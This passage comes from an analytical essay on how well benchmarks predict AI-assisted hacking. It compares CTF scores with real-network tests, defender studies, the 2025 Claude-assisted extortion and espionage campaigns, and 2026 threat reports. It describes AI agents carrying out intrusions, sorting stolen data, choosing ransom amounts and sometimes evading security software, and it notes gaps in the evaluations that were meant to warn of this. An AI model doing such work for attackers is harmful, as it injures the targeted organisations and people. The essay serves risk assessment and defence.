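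CTF scores were a poor predictor of how well agents did on the real network. GPT-5 did about equally well on Cybench with CyAgent and with ARTEMIS, the researchers' own software, but on the real network it scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues think this is because ARTEMIS helps with planning and long-running work, which short puzzles barely require. Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly better than GPT-5 on the network when both used CyAgent, despite a lower CTF score.

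The comparison with people somewhat supports the view that puzzles understate how much AI helps people do harm. GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the Cybench challenges, yet with ARTEMIS it outscored five of the ten professionals. Another version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, outscored nine. Lin and colleagues argue that puzzles leave out the advantage of running many agents at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight in parallel.

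The agents made more false reports than people did. 55% of the findings from GPT-5 with ARTEMIS were valid, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports. A criminal may not mind wasting time on false leads, unless checking them alerts someone. The researchers who built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring. Another limitation is that finding a weakness is only part of an intrusion.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, come close to isolating the effect of one simplification, that the contestant knows a particular place has a weakness. They gave GPT-5.5 real web applications with 110 weaknesses to find and exploit. The model exploited 16% of them when it had only each application's address, and 33% when it had more concrete hints about where and what the weaknesses were. So the search accounted for a good part of the difficulty, but the model still failed to exploit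 two-thirds of the weaknesses even with the hints.

### Live competitions

The same model and agent software can do much worse on new challenges from a live competition than on published ones. In Lin and colleagues' figures, CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the public Cybench challenges. In Tang and colleagues' contest, it solved 3 of the 17 new challenges, or 18%. With Opus 4.1, CyAgent solved 38% of the public challenges and 12% of the new ones. Leaked solutions may explain some of the drop, but the new challenges may also have been harder. With better agent software, the same Sonnet model solved 12 of the 17, so CyAgent's score on the new challenges greatly understated what the model could do.

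The largest comparison with people comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI. About 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, and 46% of the others did. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the teams without AI overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

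Like RAND's trial, NeuroGrid seems to show less skilled people gaining more from AI. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and people who set up an agent for a contest are probably more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams finished nothing, perhaps because many were casual entrants. The ratio of 1.69 among the top teams is probably less distorted, though those teams weren't randomly assigned either. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* offers the results as advice to security managers, which requires stronger evidence of cause and effect than the contest's design can provide.

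A short contest can also make a model look stronger relative to people than a longer one would. In June 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in a contest for technology companies, where it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th.

### What defenders change

Active defenders make each failed attempt riskier for an attacker. Several studies have measured part of this effect, mostly with AI agents as the defenders.

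*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran an attacking agent against simulated networks with and without a defending agent. Depending on the network, the attacker succeeded on 41% to 100% of its targets without a defender and on 0% to 55% with one. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the most effective arrangement of defenders cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network, the attacker took over 45% fewer machines and moved at a third of the speed when a defender was present.

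Those results may overstate how well the defence works. In one arrangement, the defending agent had full control of every machine, which few companies would give an AI agent. Sessions on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, and locking down a network is easier when no real staff need to use it. The researchers work for companies that sell security AI and simulated networks, and one of the defending models was their own. On the company network, that model noticed the attacker in a tenth of the time Opus 4.6 took, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number it took with no defender.

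A fairer contest also requires the defender to keep its services running. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested AI agents under that requirement and found no significant difference between how well they attacked and how well they defended.

Evidence on passive defences is mixed. None of the seven models tested in *PACEbench* got past its defences. Liu and colleagues' newer agents sometimes altered an attack so that security software on the target no longer stopped it, but they also set off traps and left warning signs. In Irregular's tasks on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at almost everything else. If stealth improves more slowly than other hacking skills, puzzles will increasingly overstate what models can do against companies that monitor their networks, but will remain a better guide to attacks on companies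 that don't.

AISI said in May 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but in July it reported that the ranges still had no active defenders. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people attack the same defended network with and without AI. That trial would measure uplift directly, because it would show whether defenders stop attackers with AI more or less often than attackers without it.

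## The intrusions of 2025: did harm arrive before the tests gave warning?

Criminals and spies were using AI agents against real networks in 2025, before anyone had run such a trial. Anthropic reported two campaigns that used its Claude models, one in August and one in November. When these campaigns took place, Anthropic's tests had found no hacking ability that it considered catastrophic, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model "High" for hacking.

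### The two campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported 17 organisations hit, without the qualification "potentially". The criminal threatened to publish the stolen records unless the victims paid, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude carried out parts of the intrusions, sorted the stolen data and helped decide how much to ask for. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

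In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

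Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as what data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a stolen database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The results needed checking because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

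### What the tests had said

Between May and September 2025, Anthropic published three system cards with cyber results. In May, it concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 showed no "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking. In August, it reported a small improvement for Opus 4.1. At the end of September, about two weeks after detecting GTG-1002, it released Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* calls that model "very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations".

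Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the threshold itself. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in this area in February 2026, as a precaution, six months after GPT-5 launched without that rating.

| Date | Test result or rating | Campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: nothing catastrophic | |
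| By mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: early-warning level | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: small improvement; GPT-5: not "High" | Anthropic reports the extortion |
| Mid-September 2025 | | Anthropic detects GTG-1002 |
| End of September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: catastrophe "very unlikely" | |
| October 2025 | Anthropic describes an "inflection point" | |
| November 2025 | | Anthropic reports GTG-1002 |
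| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: OpenAI's first "High" | |

Both campaigns came months before OpenAI's first "High" rating. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude models, so the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI's tests were slow. It is better to compare the campaigns with what Anthropic had written about Claude.

### Could Claude run a mostly autonomous operation?

Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that, according to feedback from its expert testers, the model "was unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". That looks wrong in hindsight, because Claude had just done most of the tactical work in a real espionage campaign. The group was presumably using an older Claude model, since Sonnet 4.5 wasn't on sale when Anthropic detected the campaign, but Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the older models on almost every test.

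Part of the explanation is that Anthropic tested its models without the kind of software and human involvement that GTG-1002 used. The group had written software to divide the work among several agents and keep track of progress, and people stepped in at the main decisions. Anthropic's most realistic tests were simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and on five of them no Claude model obtained any of the important data. For these tests, Anthropic gave the models an ordinary command line. In May it had also given them specialised attack software, but it dropped this because the models had improved.

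This is the elicitation problem again. Anthropic warned in the card that more computation, better scaffolding and repeated attempts might bring out ability that the tests had missed. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives an example from CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of the tasks with a budget of $2 each. With 30 attempts, it succeeded on 66.7%, at a cost of about $45 per task, which a state intelligence service can afford.

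The tests also gave a lot of weight to skills the campaign didn't need. Many were flag-finding puzzles, including the set described in Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, and Sonnet 4.5 solved almost none of the hardest ones. But GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, so a low score on expert-level puzzles couldn't rule this harm out.

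The testers' statement in the card may still be literally true. The campaign wasn't technically advanced, and there is no agreement on whether a campaign counts as "mostly-autonomous" when people still approve each major step. Anthropic's investigation began in mid-September and took ten days, so some of its staff probably knew about the campaign before the card came out, and they may not have thought it contradicted the testers. But a reader who wanted to know whether Claude could do most of the work in a real intrusion would have got the wrong answer from the card.

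The puzzle scores, however, overstated how often real intrusions would succeed. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, or 51%, when allowed 30 attempts at each. If "a handful" means four or five, GTG-1002 got into about 15% of its targets. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic cut the campaign short, but anyone who took 51% as the chance of breaking into a given organisation would have greatly overestimated it.

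### No formal level to cross

Anthropic's tests could not have triggered a cyber threshold in 2025 because, according to all three system cards, its policy didn't have one. The policy named cyber operations as an ability that might require stronger safeguards, but didn't define the level at which it would. In August, Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1 and gave the lack of a formal threshold as its reason.

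Anthropic had descriptions of what it was worried about instead of a threshold. In May, it listed two main scenarios for the lower of two informal danger levels. In one, AI helps people carry out more attacks of a kind already known to be capable of causing an economic catastrophe. In the other, unsophisticated criminals carry out many more small attacks.

The extortion campaign resembles the scenario of many small attacks, but was far smaller. Anthropic put the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of the lower figure. Recovering from an attack costs victims more than the ransom, but not thousands of times more. So the campaign doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that its models posed no catastrophic risk. A thousand such criminals would have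 collected $8.5 billion, which would begin to matter compared with the annual cost of cyberattacks. Whether this level of ability is a serious danger therefore depends on how many criminals use it, which a test of the model can't measure.

GTG-1002 is closer to a scenario that Anthropic listed in September, in which AI helps the most advanced groups carry out more attacks or more damaging ones. The card notes that a model might make a difference to such groups by contributing only a small part of an attack. Anthropic has not put a figure on the damage from the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how serious it was. The campaign might not have met OpenAI's lower threshold either, since that threshold describes automating a whole operation, and people were still making the main decisions.

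The lack of a threshold for ordinary crime explains more of what happened than any error in the scores. In May, Opus 4 had solved 12 of 15 puzzles about attacking websites, including all 11 of the easy ones. Anthropic explained in the same card that websites are the largest target for large-scale cybercrime, and that a model could be a real help to attackers even with moderate success rates. That was a fairly good warning of ordinary crime, three months before the extortion report, but no score on those puzzles would have obliged Anthropic to do anything. A threshold for ordinary crime would have had a drawback, because people use the same skills to find and fix weaknesses in their own websites.

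### A trend that was clearer afterwards

Anthropic might still have acted on the speed of progress. In October 2025, it wrote that AI had reached "an inflection point" in cybersecurity, and that Claude's success rate on Cybench had doubled in six months. With ten attempts per challenge, Sonnet 3.7 had solved 35.9% of the challenges in February, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%.

The doubling depends on the score of Sonnet 4.5, which came out after both campaigns had begun, so the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic saw the danger coming and did nothing. Anthropic also gave the extortion campaign as one of its reasons for believing in an inflection point, so the harm was part of the evidence for the warning. The comparison available in August looked like slow progress, with Opus 4 solving 16 of 35 challenges and Opus 4.1 solving 18 of the same set.

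An earlier sign came in May, when Anthropic reported that a Claude model had solved one of its network challenges without special help for the first time, and that it expected further improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a more formal signal when it reached Google's early-warning level, which shows that a developer can set a level below the threshold and notice when a model reaches it. But that warning was about Google's models, and nothing required Anthropic to respond to it.

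Anthropic responded to the campaigns by banning the accounts, telling the authorities and building new ways to detect similar activity, but harm had already happened. For its tests to prompt the same work earlier, Anthropic would have needed to decide in advance which score was high enough. The Cybench trend was also about to stop being useful for this, since a score of 76.5% can't double again.

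### A share of the work is not a gain

Many security specialists would object to treating either campaign as proof of uplift. The 80% to 90% figure describes how GTG-1002 divided its work between people and AI, not how much more it achieved than it could have without AI. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and state hackers were breaking into companies and government agencies long before language models existed.

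One can still estimate how much labour AI might have saved, if the limit on the group was its operators' time:

gain in targets per operator = human work per target without AI ÷ human work per target with AI

The result depends heavily on what would have happened without AI. In the table, 100% represents the work of attacking one target entirely by hand. The figures are invented, except for Anthropic's estimate that people did 10% to 20% of the work.

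| Assumption | Human work without AI | Human work with AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People would have done everything by hand | 100% | 10–20% | 5 to 10 times |
| Ordinary scripts would have done half | 50% | 10–20% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| Same, with extra human work that Anthropic couldn't see | 50% | 20–30% | 1.7 to 2.5 times |

The extra work in the last row is plausible because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not all the effort that went into writing the group's software or checking false findings by other means. More targets per operator also won't produce proportionally more successes if the additional targets are harder or the work on each is worse.

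Sceptics can also point out that the tools were ordinary and that most of the targets seem to have kept the intruders out. But Anthropic argues that if the group needed no special software beyond what connected Claude to those tools, less skilled groups could copy it. Both points can be right, since a method can help an expert group only a little and still spread to people it helps a lot.

Anthropic also cites speed as evidence. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which no person could do. This shows that the group had automated its work, but not that it needed AI to do so, since ordinary scripts are also faster than people. The sorting of stolen documents is better evidence, because a script can't easily judge which parts of a database an intelligence service would want.

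The extortion campaign is a somewhat stronger case for uplift, since it seems to have involved only one criminal. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that a single person could now do what might once have required a team (repeated in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). But he was talking about sophisticated attackers, and this one was probably not a beginner, having given Claude written guidance on preferred techniques. Lone criminals also extorted companies before AI, and nobody knows how many of the 17 organisations this one could have attacked without it.

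All of these claims come from Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence and ends its report on GTG-1002 by urging security teams to adopt AI. But it also admitted that spies had used its own product to break into government agencies, which is bad publicity. Its commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation of the details, but a weak reason to doubt that the campaigns took place.

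### Spies and novices in the same autumn

RAND's trial, in which chatbots gave people little clear help with hacking, began in the same month that Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 spying campaign. The two findings are compatible, because the trial measured whether less skilled people could finish an attack at all, while the campaign suggests that AI saved skilled people a lot of work. The spies had skills that most of RAND's participants lacked, and they used agents that ran commands themselves rather than a chatbot that gave advice. They also had many targets and more time than the trial's eight hours.

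The number of people who try matters as well as their skill. Suppose AI enables one person in 200 to break into an organisation that they couldn't have broken into before. RAND gave AI to about 78 people, so there would be a 68% chance (0.995⁷⁸) that the trial included no such person. But if 10,000 people with bad intentions had the same help, about 50 of them would succeed. A trial can therefore correctly find almost no effect on the typical participant even while AI-assisted intrusions keep happening.

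Some evidence from the same year suggests that people with little skill also benefited. In August, Anthropic reported that people with few technical skills had used Claude to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. It also described North Koreans who held remote programming jobs under false identities and seemed unable to do basic technical work without AI. These cases come closer to measuring uplift than GTG-1002 does, because Anthropic gives some indication of how capable the people were on their own. But Anthropic inferred this from their conversations with Claude, and someone who asks a model for help with everything may be lazy rather than incapable.

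### The threat reports of 2026

The method that GTG-1002 used appears to have spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) relays Anthropic's observation that people were often overseers. The cases include:

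- a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body;
- criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang, who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers;
- a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, and whose automated search for software flaws produced more than a dozen possible new ones in a month;
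- a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

The search for new flaws goes beyond what GTG-1002 did with standard tools. A low success rate can still mean a lot of harm, since a single break-in at the software provider exposed 200 organisations.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop reported that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The cases only partly support these claims. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates studying computer engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. These people had less experience than a state hacking team, but they weren't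 novices in the sense that most uplift trials use.

Anthropic now looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation to try to describe uplift, meaning how much more harm was caused with AI than would have been caused without it. This is the right comparison, but Anthropic can observe only what happened with AI. It has to judge what the attackers could have done without AI from what similar operations used to require.

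*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of what is typical because it covers a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, as the GTG-1002 campaign did.

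The researchers scored each account's risk by combining how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For detection to explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding the riskier accounts relative to the low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, but not impossible, since the company was building new detection systems in response to this kind of attack.

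Among these accounts, a person's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28). AI may have made skill less important, but the way the accounts were selected could also help explain the result. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail about malicious activity to classify, so beginners who tried something and soon gave up are probably missing. Leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is.

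### What incident data miss

Reports of real attacks have an advantage over tests because the harm they describe is real. They can prove that a kind of attack is possible, but they are much worse at showing how common it is or how fast it is growing.

Anthropic can't see attackers who use another company's model or run a downloaded model on their own machines. It also misses some who use Claude. GTG-1002 was active enough for long enough that Anthropic noticed, but someone who asks a few careful questions a week might never stand out. Several of the criminals in the 2026 report used stolen access to Claude, so their activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. The reports therefore understate how much AI-assisted crime there is.

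Other features of the evidence can make AI misuse look worse than it is. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so a reader who takes them as typical will overestimate what most attackers do with AI. Attackers may also exaggerate their success, and some of the information about what they stole comes from records they wrote with Claude's help.

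Anthropic also stops the campaigns it finds, so nobody learns how many of its 30 targets GTG-1002 would eventually have breached. These interruptions make the attackers look less successful than they might have been with an unmonitored model.

Trends are even harder to interpret. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company detects 5 campaigns one year and 20 the next. If it caught 10% of campaigns in both years, the total rose from 50 to 200. If it caught 10% in the first year and 40% in the second, there were 50 campaigns each year and only detection improved. The published reports don't give a detection rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure one.

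Evidence about the most capable models is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026. Its safeguards may be working, attackers may have had little opportunity to use the models, or some may have used them without being caught by Anthropic's monitoring.
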